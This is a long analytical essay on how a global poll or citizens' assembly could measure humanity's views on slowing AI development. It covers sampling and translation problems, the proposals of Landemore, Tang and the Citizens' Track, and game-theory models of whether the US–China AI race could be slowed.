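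The lottery was least random in its last step, when hosts recruited members. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, but some members knew their hosts from language courses or civil society work, and some hosts recruited relatives of their friends. Many hosts had little choice, because lockdowns ruled out door knocking in many places. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it hard to approach strangers about a political event, and one in Latin America thought it too dangerous to recruit in the street. *The Core Assembly* (2021), a post on the sortition blog Equality by Lot, fairly describes the selection as a mixture of "allotment and co-optation". UNA-UK claimed that anyone on earth could be selected. The lottery could pick any location, but a person's chance of selection depended heavily on whom she knew.

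People who know the staff of a local charity may be more sociable and more interested in public affairs than their neighbours. The quotas could not correct for this, because they covered only age, sex, education and opinion on climate. A sample can therefore match its targets almost perfectly and still differ from the population in ways that affect the result.

The members' backgrounds were also more varied than their arguments. About a third had told recruiters that climate change was not a global crisis, yet the evaluators found no denial of climate change in the discussions. They also heard no one reject economic growth, and members paid little attention to adapting to a warmer climate. The briefing may partly explain this, since the expert committee had chosen to focus on what could happen within five years. The recruitment question was poor too. Many members felt that they had known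 too little to answer it, and people can care about the climate but dislike the word "crisis", so some of the supposed sceptics were probably not sceptics. If organisers want supporters and opponents of a slowdown in an assembly on AI, they should ask candidates about a concrete choice and let them say that they have no view.

Politeness hid some of the remaining disagreement. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to complain about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their island, but kept quiet to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. An assembly that put Americans and Chinese in the same small groups to discuss whether their countries should slow AI down would have the same problem. Many members also treated the sessions as school lessons, with facilitators as teachers and experts, whose talks were mostly prerecorded, as authorities. Members recommended making ecocide, the large-scale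 destruction of nature, a crime without examining closely how this would work. According to Curato and colleagues, they generally chose the most ambitious path without discussing its trade-offs in substance, whereas deciding how fast to develop AI is mainly a matter of weighing trade-offs.

The quality of interpretation varied. Some interpreters reduced a long personal story to a sentence, and a member from South Asia who understood Hindi noticed that an interpreter was giving opinions the Hindi speaker had not expressed. Fluent English speakers seemed more confident and tended to dominate. The evaluators suggest training interpreters and holding some discussions among people who share a language.

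### From Glasgow to the assembly on food

In a survey at the end of the first assembly, 98 per cent of respondents wanted another on the climate in 2023, but it took until 2026. The Iswe Foundation, a British charity that helped to found the first organisation, convenes the new one, the Global Citizens' Assembly. The Global Citizens' Assembly worked with Brazil's presidency of the 2025 UN climate conference, COP30, on a "Citizens' Track" for public participation. According to *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*, the track's first cycle was to involve more than 100,000 people in 30 countries, and its organisers want to reach a million people by 2028. People can organise their own local "community assemblies", while a lottery selects the members of the central "civic assembly".

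The civic assembly shrank during the planning. Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for global democracy, reported a plan for 300 members and a place "at the heart of COP30". The news outlet CarbonCopy later gave the number as 150. The final number was 105. Their first session was scheduled for 17 January 2026, about two months after COP30 ended, according to a timetable published by Democracy Without Borders. They were to discuss food and the climate online for 42 hours over eight weeks, compared with 68 hours in 2021. Cutting the membership from 300 to 105 raised the margin of error from about six percentage points to almost ten, about the same as in 2021.

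The members came from more than 60 countries, according to the Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies*. A purely proportional lottery of 105 people would usually select members from a little over 40 countries, so the organisers presumably spread the seats more widely and accepted a poorer match with the world's population. That is reasonable for an assembly that writes recommendations, but it would make a close vote harder to interpret. The Global Citizens' Assembly is also developing the model for AI governance, according to its *Where everyone on Earth can take part*.

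### People without internet access

About 2.2 billion people, more than a quarter of humanity, are offline, so online polls miss them. Suppose 65 per cent of internet users would wait for safer AI but only 40 per cent of people offline would. The worldwide figure would be 58 per cent, but an online poll would still show 65 per cent, even with a million respondents. People without internet access are poorer on average, so if Jones is right that the poor will accept more risk, online polls such as the Global Dialogues make the world look more cautious than it is.

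The best remedy for a poll is to send interviewers to people's homes with a tablet that can play the questions aloud. In an assembly, hosts can provide a room, a device and an internet connection, as they did in 2021, but taking part will still be harder for some members than for others. One woman in South America travelled 12 kilometres by motorbike to reach her host, then rode back for a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. A woman in South Asia faced her brother-in-law's disapproval for coming home late. Curato and colleagues recommend planning for power cuts and slow connections from the start and asking members when they can meet. For the people worst affected, meeting in person nearby and sharing only their conclusions with other groups online may work better than a weekly video call.

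### Places without a population register

Many countries have no complete, up-to-date register of their inhabitants. The first stage of sampling can instead use population maps based on satellite images and censuses, as in 2021. Interviewers can then list every dwelling in a small area, select some at random, and randomly choose one adult in each household. Without this last draw, they would mostly talk to whoever was at home during the day.

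The Global Assembly used its map well but let hosts with little time or money choose the people. A future assembly should pay an experienced survey firm to select the candidates and ask the hosts only to support them, so that knowing a host no longer improves anyone's chance of being selected. The firm would still miss some nomads, refugees and migrant workers living in dormitories, so it would need separate samples from camps and workplaces.

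### People who decline

Fewer than one in ten of the people YouGov surveyed for Meta's forum on chatbots took part in it. If those who come are more worried about AI than those who stay away, quotas for age and sex will not remove the difference. The best precaution is to ask everybody in the sample the main questions before inviting anyone. If 60 per cent of the whole sample favoured delay but 70 per cent of the participants did, the organisers can give less weight to the participants who favoured delay, or draw again from the volunteers.

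Organizers can also reduce refusals by offering pay, childcare and help with travel. A fee of 600 dollars is 60 days' income for somebody earning ten dollars a day and a few days' pay in a rich country. But some assembly members who lived in war zones or without reliable electricity had to spend the fee on equipment or a safe place to meet. It would be fairer to cover such costs separately and set the fee according to local wages. Casual workers may need more than money, since they can lose their job for missing a day.

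### Translating "risk" and "superintelligence"

"Risk" can mean the probability of harm, the harm itself or a gamble that might pay off. A translator who chooses a word closer to "danger" may get more cautious answers than one who chooses a word closer to "chance", and the pollster could mistake this for a difference between cultures. "Superintelligence" is harder to translate, because even in English people sometimes use it to mean AI in general. In Chinese, the word for intelligence in "artificial intelligence", *zhineng*, is also the "smart" in "smartphone", so a literal translation of "superintelligence" might suggest only a better gadget.

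The simplest solution is to avoid both words and describe what they refer to. A question could begin: *Some companies want to build machines that do nearly all intellectual work much better than any human. Imagine 100 worlds like ours in which they succeed. In ten of these worlds, the machines kill everyone.* Two translators should translate the question independently and settle their differences with a third. Interviewers should then ask speakers of each language, in villages as well as capital cities, to explain the question in their own words. This exposes misunderstandings that a translation back into English can hide.

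### Governments that forbid or watch

Some governments restrict surveys and political meetings. In China, foreign organisations have to survey through licensed domestic firms, and questions on social matters need official approval. Curato and colleagues report that the Global Assembly's regional partners in authoritarian countries had to get legal advice on how to pay the hosts, because official recognition of this kind of online activity takes at least a year. Organisers therefore need to apply early and work with local universities. Questions about delay, risk and medicine are more likely to be allowed than questions about the government's performance. If officials insist on changing the wording, the organisers should publish the changes and use the original wording elsewhere.

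Even when a government permits a survey, respondents may guess which answer it prefers and not feel free to give another, especially if it has already declared a position on slowing AI. Surveys can protect them with randomised response. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell whether a yes came from the coin or the person's opinion. If 70 per cent say yes, the coin accounts for about 50 points. The other 20 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 40 per cent of the population would truthfully say yes.

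The protection makes the results less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is 5.7 percentage points instead of 3.0, so the pollster needs about three and a half times as many people for the same accuracy. Some respondents will also distrust the procedure or fail to follow it.

Discussion is harder to keep private, because other members hear what each person says. The Global Assembly asked its members not to take screenshots, since some wanted to remain anonymous. Letting members use pseudonyms and turn off their cameras would also help. The safest course is to hold the final vote by secret ballot and let people stay silent in the discussion. Organisers should not invite people where taking part could lead to their arrest, even if this leaves their country out of the sample.

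### A world sample without mainland China

Mainland China has about 17 per cent of the world's people. If a poll left it out, the organisers could still calculate how much opinion there might change the result. Suppose 70 per cent of people in the rest of the world would wait for safer AI. They make up 58 per cent of humanity (0.83 × 70), so they are a majority even if everyone in mainland China disagrees. The same is true of any figure above about 60 per cent, or about 63 once the margin of error for a sample of 1,000 people is included. If fewer than about 40 per cent would wait, there would be no majority for waiting even if everyone in mainland China favoured it. Between 40 and 60 per cent, the sample cannot show what most of humanity wants.

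Even a clear result would carry less political weight if the sample left out China. China is one of the two countries that build most frontier AI, and its government could easily dismiss a result if nobody there had been asked. People from Taiwan or Chinese emigrants could not stand in for people in China, because they have lived under different governments and seen different news.

People in China can take part in polls and assemblies on some subjects. The Global Assembly had 18 places for people from China and a Chinese organisation to coordinate them, and Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed about 2,000 Chinese adults on AI regulation. Those subjects may have been less sensitive than an AI slowdown that the government suspects would serve American interests. If officials refuse a joint exercise, a Chinese university might still agree to ask its own sample the same questions and publish the answers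 separately.

A survey in China would be useful even if fear or censorship made it inaccurate. If 55 per cent of people elsewhere would wait, then without data from China the figure for humanity could be anywhere from 46 to 63 per cent. If a Chinese survey showed only that between 40 and 70 per cent of people there would wait, the range would narrow to 52 to 58 per cent, so a majority of humanity would be for waiting.

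## Proposals for a global exercise on the pace of AI

In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a citizens' assembly on how fast companies should develop AI, partly to give rival companies and governments a source they could all trust. It is the only one of the main proposals for consulting the world about AI that is specifically about pace. The others are about what people want from AI in general or leave the question open. Most of them mention safety, but none includes a question about how much delay people would accept for it. Their procedures could still be used for a question about pace.

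### From chatbots to a world assembly

In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, 17 of them Nobel laureates, called on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to prepare for much more powerful AI. A month later Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, objected that their statement mentioned society only as a beneficiary. If there were a few years to spare, she would hold deliberations in person in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly. As there may not be, she wants to begin with something faster and add the slower procedures later:

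| | Consultation by chatbot | Online deliberation | Citizens' assemblies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Users of the big AI services, possibly hundreds of millions | People who talk to one another in real time, with AI facilitators | Assembly members in every country and region, then a global assembly |
| How long it takes | Months | Longer, but still fast | Several years |
| Who runs and pays for it | AI companies | AI companies | Governments and the United Nations |
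| What comes out | A short interim draft | A fuller text that corrects the draft | A text that confirms, amends or replaces the earlier ones |

The consultation would ask people what, if anything, they want AI to do for them, what it should never do, who should govern it, and by what principles. The final text would be a global "constitution" for AI that no court could enforce.

None of these questions is about speed. Some people might answer that AI should never build its own successor, a limit that would affect the pace, but many would probably mention surveillance, weapons or fake videos. Even if everyone agreed that AI must never endanger humanity, that would not show whether they would wait five years to lower the danger from 5 to 4 per cent.

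Landemore's order means that some document will exist even if AI advances quickly. But an early draft may influence everything after it, because an assembly of 100 people may hesitate to reject a text that 200 million have helped to write. Landemore wants the slower procedures to take over before the draft becomes fixed. Organisers could test the draft's influence by withholding it from half of the national assemblies until they have written their own recommendations.

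For the online deliberation, Landemore asks Meta to repeat its community forums at the scale of its AI service, which has about a billion monthly users. In *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late*, Gardels cites a smaller, existing example, Engaged California. The state government runs this platform, which uses AI to help residents deliberate about AI's effects on work and society.

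Deliberation on Meta's scale would change how participants' questions to experts are handled. A million people in groups of ten would make 100,000 groups, and if each sent one question, the experts could answer only a tiny fraction. AI would have to choose the questions or answer them itself, which would give it far more influence than the software that manages the speaking queue has in the Stanford forums. A random sample of a few thousand would be enough to measure opinion, so the best reason to include a million people is that they would learn about the subject and have a say.

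### What AI companies have already tried

Landemore tells Anthropic that its own researchers have proved the consultation can work. In 2023 they and the Collective Intelligence Project collected principles from about 1,000 Americans for a constitution, a document that sets out how an AI model should behave. They trained a model on these principles, and in some areas its answers were less biased than those of the standard model, which followed principles the company wrote. In 2025, according to Landemore, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages within a week. It asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for.

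The interviews show that a company can question many people quickly, and the 2023 experiment shows that it can train a usable model on the public's principles. But participants did not have to give anything up in either case. The Americans in the experiment were deciding how a chatbot should behave, which the company can change later, and the Claude users in the interviews were describing their own habits and hopes. Anthropic also returned to its old method in January 2026, when a small internal team wrote a new constitution for Claude with input from the model and a few outside experts.

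In 2023, OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for collecting public input on the use of AI. Landemore, who advised the programme, writes that it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support.

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) reviews the purpose, design and results of such projects by Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. A company that wants to consult people about the pace of AI should say in advance what it will do if they prefer to go slower.

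### AI as interviewer and note-taker

An AI interviewer can ask people what they mean, which a printed questionnaire can't. If a man in Lagos says he would wait for safer AI, the interviewer can ask whether he would still wait if his mother needed a new medicine that the wait would delay. It can also explain "superintelligence" again in Yoruba if he doesn't understand it. Human interviewers can do this too, but training thousands of them to do it consistently is expensive.

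This flexibility makes the answers harder to compare. The man may change his mind when he thinks of his mother, while a woman asked about her grandchildren may not. The AI should therefore read out the main question and the possible answers word for word, record the choice and only then ask for reasons. Organisers could also randomly assign people to human interviewers or to AI interviewers that use different companies' models. If 60 per cent wanted to wait after talking to one model and 50 per cent after talking to another, the organisers would know the interviewer was affecting the result.

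AI is most useful for reading long answers. If 81,000 people each gave 500 words of reasons, one person reading full-time would need about a year and a half to finish them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that AI summaries address the poor representativeness of deliberations, which have usually been limited to tens or hundreds of people. The summaries remove this limit on size, but a large group of volunteers can be as unrepresentative of the population as a small one.

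Summaries can also hide disagreement. Landemore wants the consultation to produce a minimal statement that most people endorse. Suppose 60 per cent of people would wait a year for safer AI and 40 per cent would not. Nearly all of them would endorse "AI should be developed responsibly and benefit everyone", so a model asked to find common ground might write that and omit the split, which is what a government needs to know. Landemore would also report the results by region. She expects people in the West to favour precaution and people in Africa and India to put development first. Regional results would still hide differences of opinion within a region, such as between a healthy student and a cancer patient in the same city.

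Organisers can count answers to the main question with an ordinary program, because the choices are fixed. They need AI only to sort and summarise the reasons people give. They can check the summary by showing it to a few hundred randomly chosen respondents and asking each whether it includes their reason.

### Objections to a consultation run by AI companies

The users of AI services are not a representative sample of humanity. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June, about one person in eight. Gemini and Meta's assistant have similar numbers, but many people use more than one service, and none of the three officially operates in mainland China. A poll of users would also miss people who dislike AI enough to avoid it, and they may have the strongest views on slowing it down. If a billion users answered and 90 per cent wanted faster development, the share of humanity that wanted it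 could still be anywhere from 11 to 99 per cent.

Landemore concedes that a document based on such a group would have limited legitimacy, but replies that every constitution people now accept began with an exclusion at least as serious. Men wrote most of the early democratic ones for men, and later generations corrected them instead of declaring them void. This is a reasonable defence of a statement of principles, which people can amend, but a weaker defence of a decision about pace. The US constitution took more than 130 years to guarantee women the vote, and if a hasty launch of superintelligence killed everyone, nobody would be left to correct the mistake.

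The models' values are another problem. The Economist compared 25 frontier models with World Values Survey respondents in 88 countries. According to Landemore, the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some models' answers were more secular or more individualist than those of any society on earth. The models also tended to reduce the world's moral diversity to a narrower range. Suppose a respondent says she would not hurry superintelligence because God decides when people die. A very secular model might classify her answer as "misunderstood the question", although she gave a clear reason for not wanting the benefit.

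Landemore suggests that several models could debate the draft, which would leave a record of their disagreements for outsiders to inspect. Researchers could also examine what happens inside the models. But a debate will not reveal a bias that all the models share. The online deliberation is a better safeguard, because people would check and correct what the models wrote. It will work only if the group includes people whose views the models tend to miss.

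The companies also have a stake in the answer, because faster development may help those that are behind, and rules may help the leaders keep their rivals behind. In Landemore's plan, the companies would own the services that reach people and the models that summarise their answers. She accepts this because she thinks no government is moving fast enough. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly and guarantee that a process started by companies "does not end as one owned by them".

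By the time that guarantee applies, the companies could already have chosen the first questions and written the first summary. An independent body could write the questions, keep the raw answers and decide which models summarise them, so that the companies provided only access to their users. Instead of relying on those users, it could also have a survey firm take an AI interviewer on a tablet to a random sample of homes. This would still allow follow-up questions and many languages, and would include people who have never used a chatbot.

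### Proposals from outside the companies

Connected by Data, a British nonprofit, campaigns for the public to have a say in how data and AI are used. In mid-2024 its researcher Tim Davies held interviews and workshops on global deliberation about AI. Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, describes five templates. They are meant for AI in general, but organisers could adapt each of them to a question about pace:

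| Template | How it could deal with pace | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Review of AI summits and scientific reports | A panel of citizens studies experts' estimates of the risk and tells governments how much of it is acceptable | The panel may have to ignore pace if the summit or report does |
| Independent global assembly | An assembly like that of 2021 weighs delay against risk | No authority has to respond |
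| Dialogues spread around the world | Local groups discuss the same question | Groups recruit in different ways, so their answers are hard to combine |
| Collective intelligence supported by technology | Large numbers of people submit and rate arguments online | Participants choose themselves |
| AI as a topic in other deliberations | An assembly on health discusses how long patients could wait for medicines developed by AI | Members see mainly one side of the trade-off |

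The last template is probably the cheapest, because somebody else has already recruited the members. An independent assembly costs more but can choose its own question. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, wanted the Global Citizens' Assembly, then in preparation, to educate and involve millions of people.

The Global Coalition for Inclusive AI proposed the most ambitious worldwide deliberation on AI. Missions Publiques, a French organisation that runs public deliberations, and the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab launched the coalition at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* describes a plan for 10,000 people from more than 100 countries to take part in local dialogues and a global deliberative poll in 2025 and 2026. Participants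 would resemble their countries' populations in age, sex and education. They would discuss AI governance in general, and the organisers hoped to influence decisions at every level from the national to the global.

An earlier Missions Publiques project had brought together more than 5,500 people in 77 countries to discuss the future of the internet. The governments of France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom supported the coalition, as did more than 80 civil society groups and companies, according to Missions Publiques' *A Coalition for Inclusive AI*.

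Before the launch, about 70 students met in Paris for a trial assembly organised with Yale. The coalition does not appear to have published any results from the 10,000 since the launch, but it was still active in March 2026, when Antoine Vergne of Missions Publiques was presenting it to other organisers. Government support and experienced organisers were evidently not enough to produce a worldwide result within the planned two years.

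### The Citizens' Track and the United Nations

Vergne spoke at the meeting that started a different project, the Citizens' Track on AI. Its organisers want to connect public deliberations around the world to official negotiations, much as the Citizens' Track on climate does at the UN climate conferences. Connected by Data and the Iswe Foundation hosted the meeting in partnership with the Swiss foreign ministry, and more than 50 people joined online.

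According to Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central to AI governance?* (2026), some of them worried that "multistakeholder" meetings, which bring together governments, companies and other organisations, mainly help those with money and specialist knowledge. Some distrusted the UN because of reports that it had censored critical speeches at an earlier AI event. Others disliked the word "citizen", which can seem to exclude refugees and immigrants.

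The Track officially opened in Geneva on 7 July 2026, during the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In the project's white paper, *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies asks officials to create "docking points", places in their procedures where they must consider the findings of public deliberations. He asks funders to pay for both local community assemblies and the institutions that would link them to global negotiations.

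The UN Dialogue does not yet offer such a place. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 participants attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations. But according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, people could not attend in a purely personal capacity, so the farmer who has never used a chatbot could have attended only as a representative.

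The Dialogue also had little to do with pace. Its main themes included unequal access to AI, human rights and the protection of children. Internazionale's *Come governare le ia* (2026) reports that nobody proposed a moratorium on research. The UN had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that most groups ranked safety first, but governments put "capacity-building" (help for countries to develop and use AI themselves) first. Governments that fear being left without AI may see a slowdown as a further delay.

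The Dialogue's co-chairs published their summary on 8 September, four days before Amodei's essay. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), and its co-chairs should work towards common understandings on priority areas. Pace could be one of those areas, but agreement will be difficult because every country has an equal seat. Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas* criticises a "glaring lack of clarity" about what the Dialogue is for.

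The Citizens' Track has concentrated on local discussion. By September about 30 organisations supported it, including the coalition from Paris, and Connected by Data was its temporary secretariat. According to the Citizens' Track on AI website, the organisers held workshops that month online, in San Francisco and in Washington to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Connected by Data's *Towards a Citizens Track on AI Governance* distinguishes short conversations, longer community assemblies and formal citizens' assemblies. In late November the Track's list of activities still consisted of meetings, submissions and preparations, with no global deliberation.

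The toolkit would be a cheap way to spread a question about delay and safety. Community discussions would produce arguments from places that pollsters rarely visit, but they would not measure world opinion.

### Asking about the trade-off directly

An exercise on pace could combine the procedures in a different order from Landemore's, starting with a random sample so that every later result has something to be compared with. The figures here are rough estimates:

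| Step | Who takes part | When | Cost | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey at home | 10,000 adults in 500 randomly chosen places | Months 4–6 | $0.5 million | Raw opinion |
| Deliberative poll | 1,000 of them, and a control group of 1,000 | Months 7–8 | $3 million | Considered judgements |
| Citizens' assembly | 100 of those who deliberated | Months 9–12 | $1 million | Written recommendations |
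| Repeat survey | Both groups of 1,000 | Month 14 | $0.1 million | How far the new opinions last |

The survey estimate assumes 50 dollars an interview. The estimates for the two deliberations use the 2021 Global Assembly's spending per member for each hour of discussion, with 20 hours for the deliberative poll and 68 for the assembly. Recruitment costs much the same for a short event as for a long one, so the poll would probably cost more than estimated. Even if the total doubled to about nine million dollars, a few governments or foundations could afford the exercise.

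The survey would use a choice experiment about delay, risk and medicines like the one described earlier. It would also vary whether the United States and China both slow down or only one of them does, because some people may accept a delay only if the rival country accepts it too. The survey would end by asking everyone one plain question about a one-year delay, because newspapers and ministers will want a percentage.

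If the survey has 20 interviews in each place and neighbours are as alike as in the earlier example (ρ = 0.1), its margin of error is about 1.7 percentage points. The deliberative poll's margin would be about five points, allowing for group members' influence on one another.

The result might look like this (the numbers are invented): *Before deliberating, half of the world's adults would wait a year if that lowered the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. After deliberating, half would wait if it lowered the risk by at least 0.5 points. In low-income countries, the reduction would have to be at least 1.5 points, or 0.7 if the medicines reached people there at the same time as everyone else.* The assembly could then turn these figures into a policy.

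In Fortune (2023), Landemore, Sorota and Tang wanted separate groups, including leaders in AI and in participatory democracy, to design their global assembly, with former assembly members among the organisers. Former members could help a great deal because they have had to follow experts through interpreters late at night. AI companies should give evidence but not control the questions. If they contribute money, they should pay it all before anyone writes a question, so that they cannot threaten to withdraw it.

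Writing, testing and translating the questions would take the first three months. Organisers who started in January 2027 would have the survey results around the end of June, too late for the UN session in May. Publishing the results early would give governments evidence they could use if AI advanced quickly, but it could influence the people about to take part in the deliberative poll. The best compromise may be to withhold the results until that poll ends two months later, unless a government asks for them because it has to decide sooner.

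The exercise would be too slow for people to judge any particular model. Amodei proposes a wait of only 60 to 90 days between models, and preparing the questions alone would take that long. People would therefore have to give a general rule, such as how far the risk must fall to justify each year of delay. Regulators could then apply that rule to models that did not exist when the survey began.

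## What effect a verdict could have on companies and governments

No company or government would have to follow the verdict of a global poll or assembly. Landemore and Tang think an assembly could slow the AI race anyway, because they believe the rivals want to slow down and would do so if they had a reason to trust one another. Other writers count on reputation, elections, company promises or government contracts to give a verdict influence.

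### The stag hunt

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. The hunters can catch the stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each could leave to catch a hare, which is a small but certain meal. Everyone would rather share the stag, so a hunter leaves only if he expects another to leave. The stag stands for AI developed slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare for the lead that a company or country gains by racing.

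If the story fits, no world government has to force anyone to slow down. The rivals need a way to check that the others are slowing down too, and a witness they all believe. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit could do the checking. But the companies hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds they apply, so Landemore and Tang doubt that their checks would reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. They want their proposed citizens' assembly to be the witness.

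Suppose the United States and China each choose between pacing and racing. The numbers show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice:

| | The rival paces | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race, in a stag hunt | 3 | 3 |
| Race, in a prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 |

In the stag hunt, a government that races scores 3 whatever its rival does. If *t* is the chance that the rival paces, a government that paces scores 4*t* on average, so it should pace when *t* is above three-quarters. If two governments each put the chance that the other will pace at 70 per cent, both will race, although they would be better off if both paced, which they would do if each put that chance at 80 per cent.

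In a prisoner's dilemma, racing while the rival paces has a payoff of 5, perhaps because the winner would dominate the world. Racing is then better than pacing, whatever the rival does. A government would race even if it were certain that its rival would pace, so a witness who confirmed the rival's restraint would not help.

Inspectors might change these payoffs. If they catch a cheating government early, its rival starts racing too and the cheating government gets 3 instead of 5. When the chance of early detection is *d*, cheating yields 5 − 2*d* on average, which is less than the 4 from pacing together if *d* is above one half. Good inspection can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If *d* is 80 per cent, cheating yields 3.4 on average, and a government should pace if it is more than 83 per cent sure that its rival will.

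Governments need less trust in each other when they have less to lose by pacing alone. If the payoff for pacing alone in the stag hunt were 2 instead of 0, 50 per cent trust would be enough. A government risks less if the wait is short or its lead is large. According to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), Amodei argues that a wider American lead would leave more room to pace safely and give Washington more leverage in negotiations. But China would have to pace from behind, and might fear that an agreement would keep it there.

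### Which game the rivals are playing

The fact that companies and governments are racing does not show whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because distrustful players race in both. The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us* reports that nine of the 12 leading AI companies set thresholds at which a model would require caution, then moved them as competition grew. Companies would do this in a prisoner's dilemma, but also in a stag hunt if they expected their rivals to do the same. If they would slow down once they were sure that the others had, they are in a stag hunt.

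Some companies might slow down if a verdict convinced them that their competitors would too. In Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*, Jacob Coxon describes developers who are worried about the technology but afraid to slow down because a competitor could pull ahead. They resemble hunters in a stag hunt who no longer trust the others to cooperate. Altman's and Musk's praise for Amodei's essay is weaker evidence, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also want the others to slow down. Anthropic's decision to postpone the main training of its next model is stronger evidence, since the company lost time by doing so.

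The governments' race looks more like a prisoner's dilemma. Trump wants to stay ahead of China because "whoever wins AI, wins" (quoted in Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek translation of an article for *Foreign Affairs*, writes that each country seems to believe it must outpace the other to become the world's dominant military and economic power. He sees little hope at present of a binding treaty on pace and proposes an international body to set standards instead.

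The two governments have agreed on limits before. In November 2024 they declared that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI, which The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) describes as a precedent. But neither government had much to gain from letting AI make such decisions, so they gave up little by agreeing. A slowdown would require them to give up something they both want.

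Whether governments are in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt may depend on their beliefs about P, the probability of catastrophe. Suppose winning the race safely is worth 6 to a country, pacing together is worth 4, and a catastrophe is worth nothing. Racing alone is then worth 6 × (1 − P), which is more than 4 only if P is below one in three. A president who believes P is 10 per cent expects 5.4 from racing alone and is in a prisoner's dilemma, but one who believes it is 50 per cent expects 3 and is in a stag hunt. An alarming accident could therefore raise governments' estimates of P enough to make an agreement possible where a witness could not.

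### Why anyone would believe an assembly

Landemore and Tang's idea has an advantage over inspection because assembly members never have to enter a laboratory, where a Chinese inspector, for example, might steal American secrets. Most members would have no career or shares in AI, and nobody could bribe or train them in advance, because nobody would know whom the lottery would choose.

But the assembly's members would know very little about whether China is secretly training a stronger model, which is what Washington most wants to find out. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that Beijing would honour a slowdown. It also thinks the assembly's Chinese members would be 90 per cent likely to vote for a slowdown if Beijing would honour it and 70 per cent likely if Beijing would cheat, since ordinary people may want a slowdown even if their government does not. A vote in favour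 would raise Washington's estimate from 60 to only 66 per cent, which is still too low for pacing in the stag hunt.

Suppose Washington hears from inspectors instead. They would have a 95 per cent chance of finding nothing suspicious if China were pacing and a 20 per cent chance if it were cheating. A clean report would raise Washington's confidence that China is pacing to 88 per cent, which is enough. These figures are invented, but an inspector's report will usually be better evidence about a data centre than a public vote.

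During the Cold War, rivals relied on their own inspectors rather than on a neutral public. Under a 1987 treaty, American and Soviet officials visited each other's missile sites. Beijing may also distrust this proposal because it came from Tang, who is Taiwan's cyber ambassador, and China claims Taiwan as its territory.

An assembly could still make inspections more credible. It could approve the inspectors and set the risk thresholds, which companies now choose for themselves. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* recommends that assemblies set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later review whether institutions acted legitimately. Members don't need to know how to find a hidden computer cluster to do this, because they can rely on experts, as a jury relies on a pathologist for the cause of death.

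### Moral weight

Landemore expects her global constitution for AI to have the same kind of influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Governments would invoke it, campaigners would cite it and states that violated it would lose some of their reputation. She concedes that many countries violate the declaration every day. She also expects countries that refuse the constitution to face material consequences, such as exclusion from joint safety research and from favourable deals on chips and computing power.

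Declarations gain moral weight slowly. The United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and the two main treaties that turned it into law took effect only in 1976, whereas Amodei is worried about what swarms of AI agents could do within a year. Governments also voted for the declaration, which makes it easier to accuse them of hypocrisy when they violate it. An assembly's verdict would lack that backing unless the United Nations or some of its members endorsed it.

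The material pressure depends on which countries apply it. The Korea Times puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent and China's at 15, so all other countries together could withhold only about a tenth. The Netherlands and Taiwan could exert more pressure, because American companies depend on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. Both would risk their most valuable exports, and Taiwan also relies on the United States for its defence.

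### Pressure through national politics

In five national polls in 2026, between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought that AI was moving too fast or should slow down, according to Hendrix. The Trump administration still rejected a slowdown, and a global poll would probably not change its position either.

Congress may be easier to influence. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin estimates that AI was the fourth or fifth most important reason for the voters' backlash in November's elections. The Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. If all of them supported a bill on pacing, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to pass the Senate. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.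 Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach, but an override would be very hard at today's level of concern. He suggests starting with measures that both parties already like, such as protecting models from theft, and attaching others to bills that Congress has to pass.

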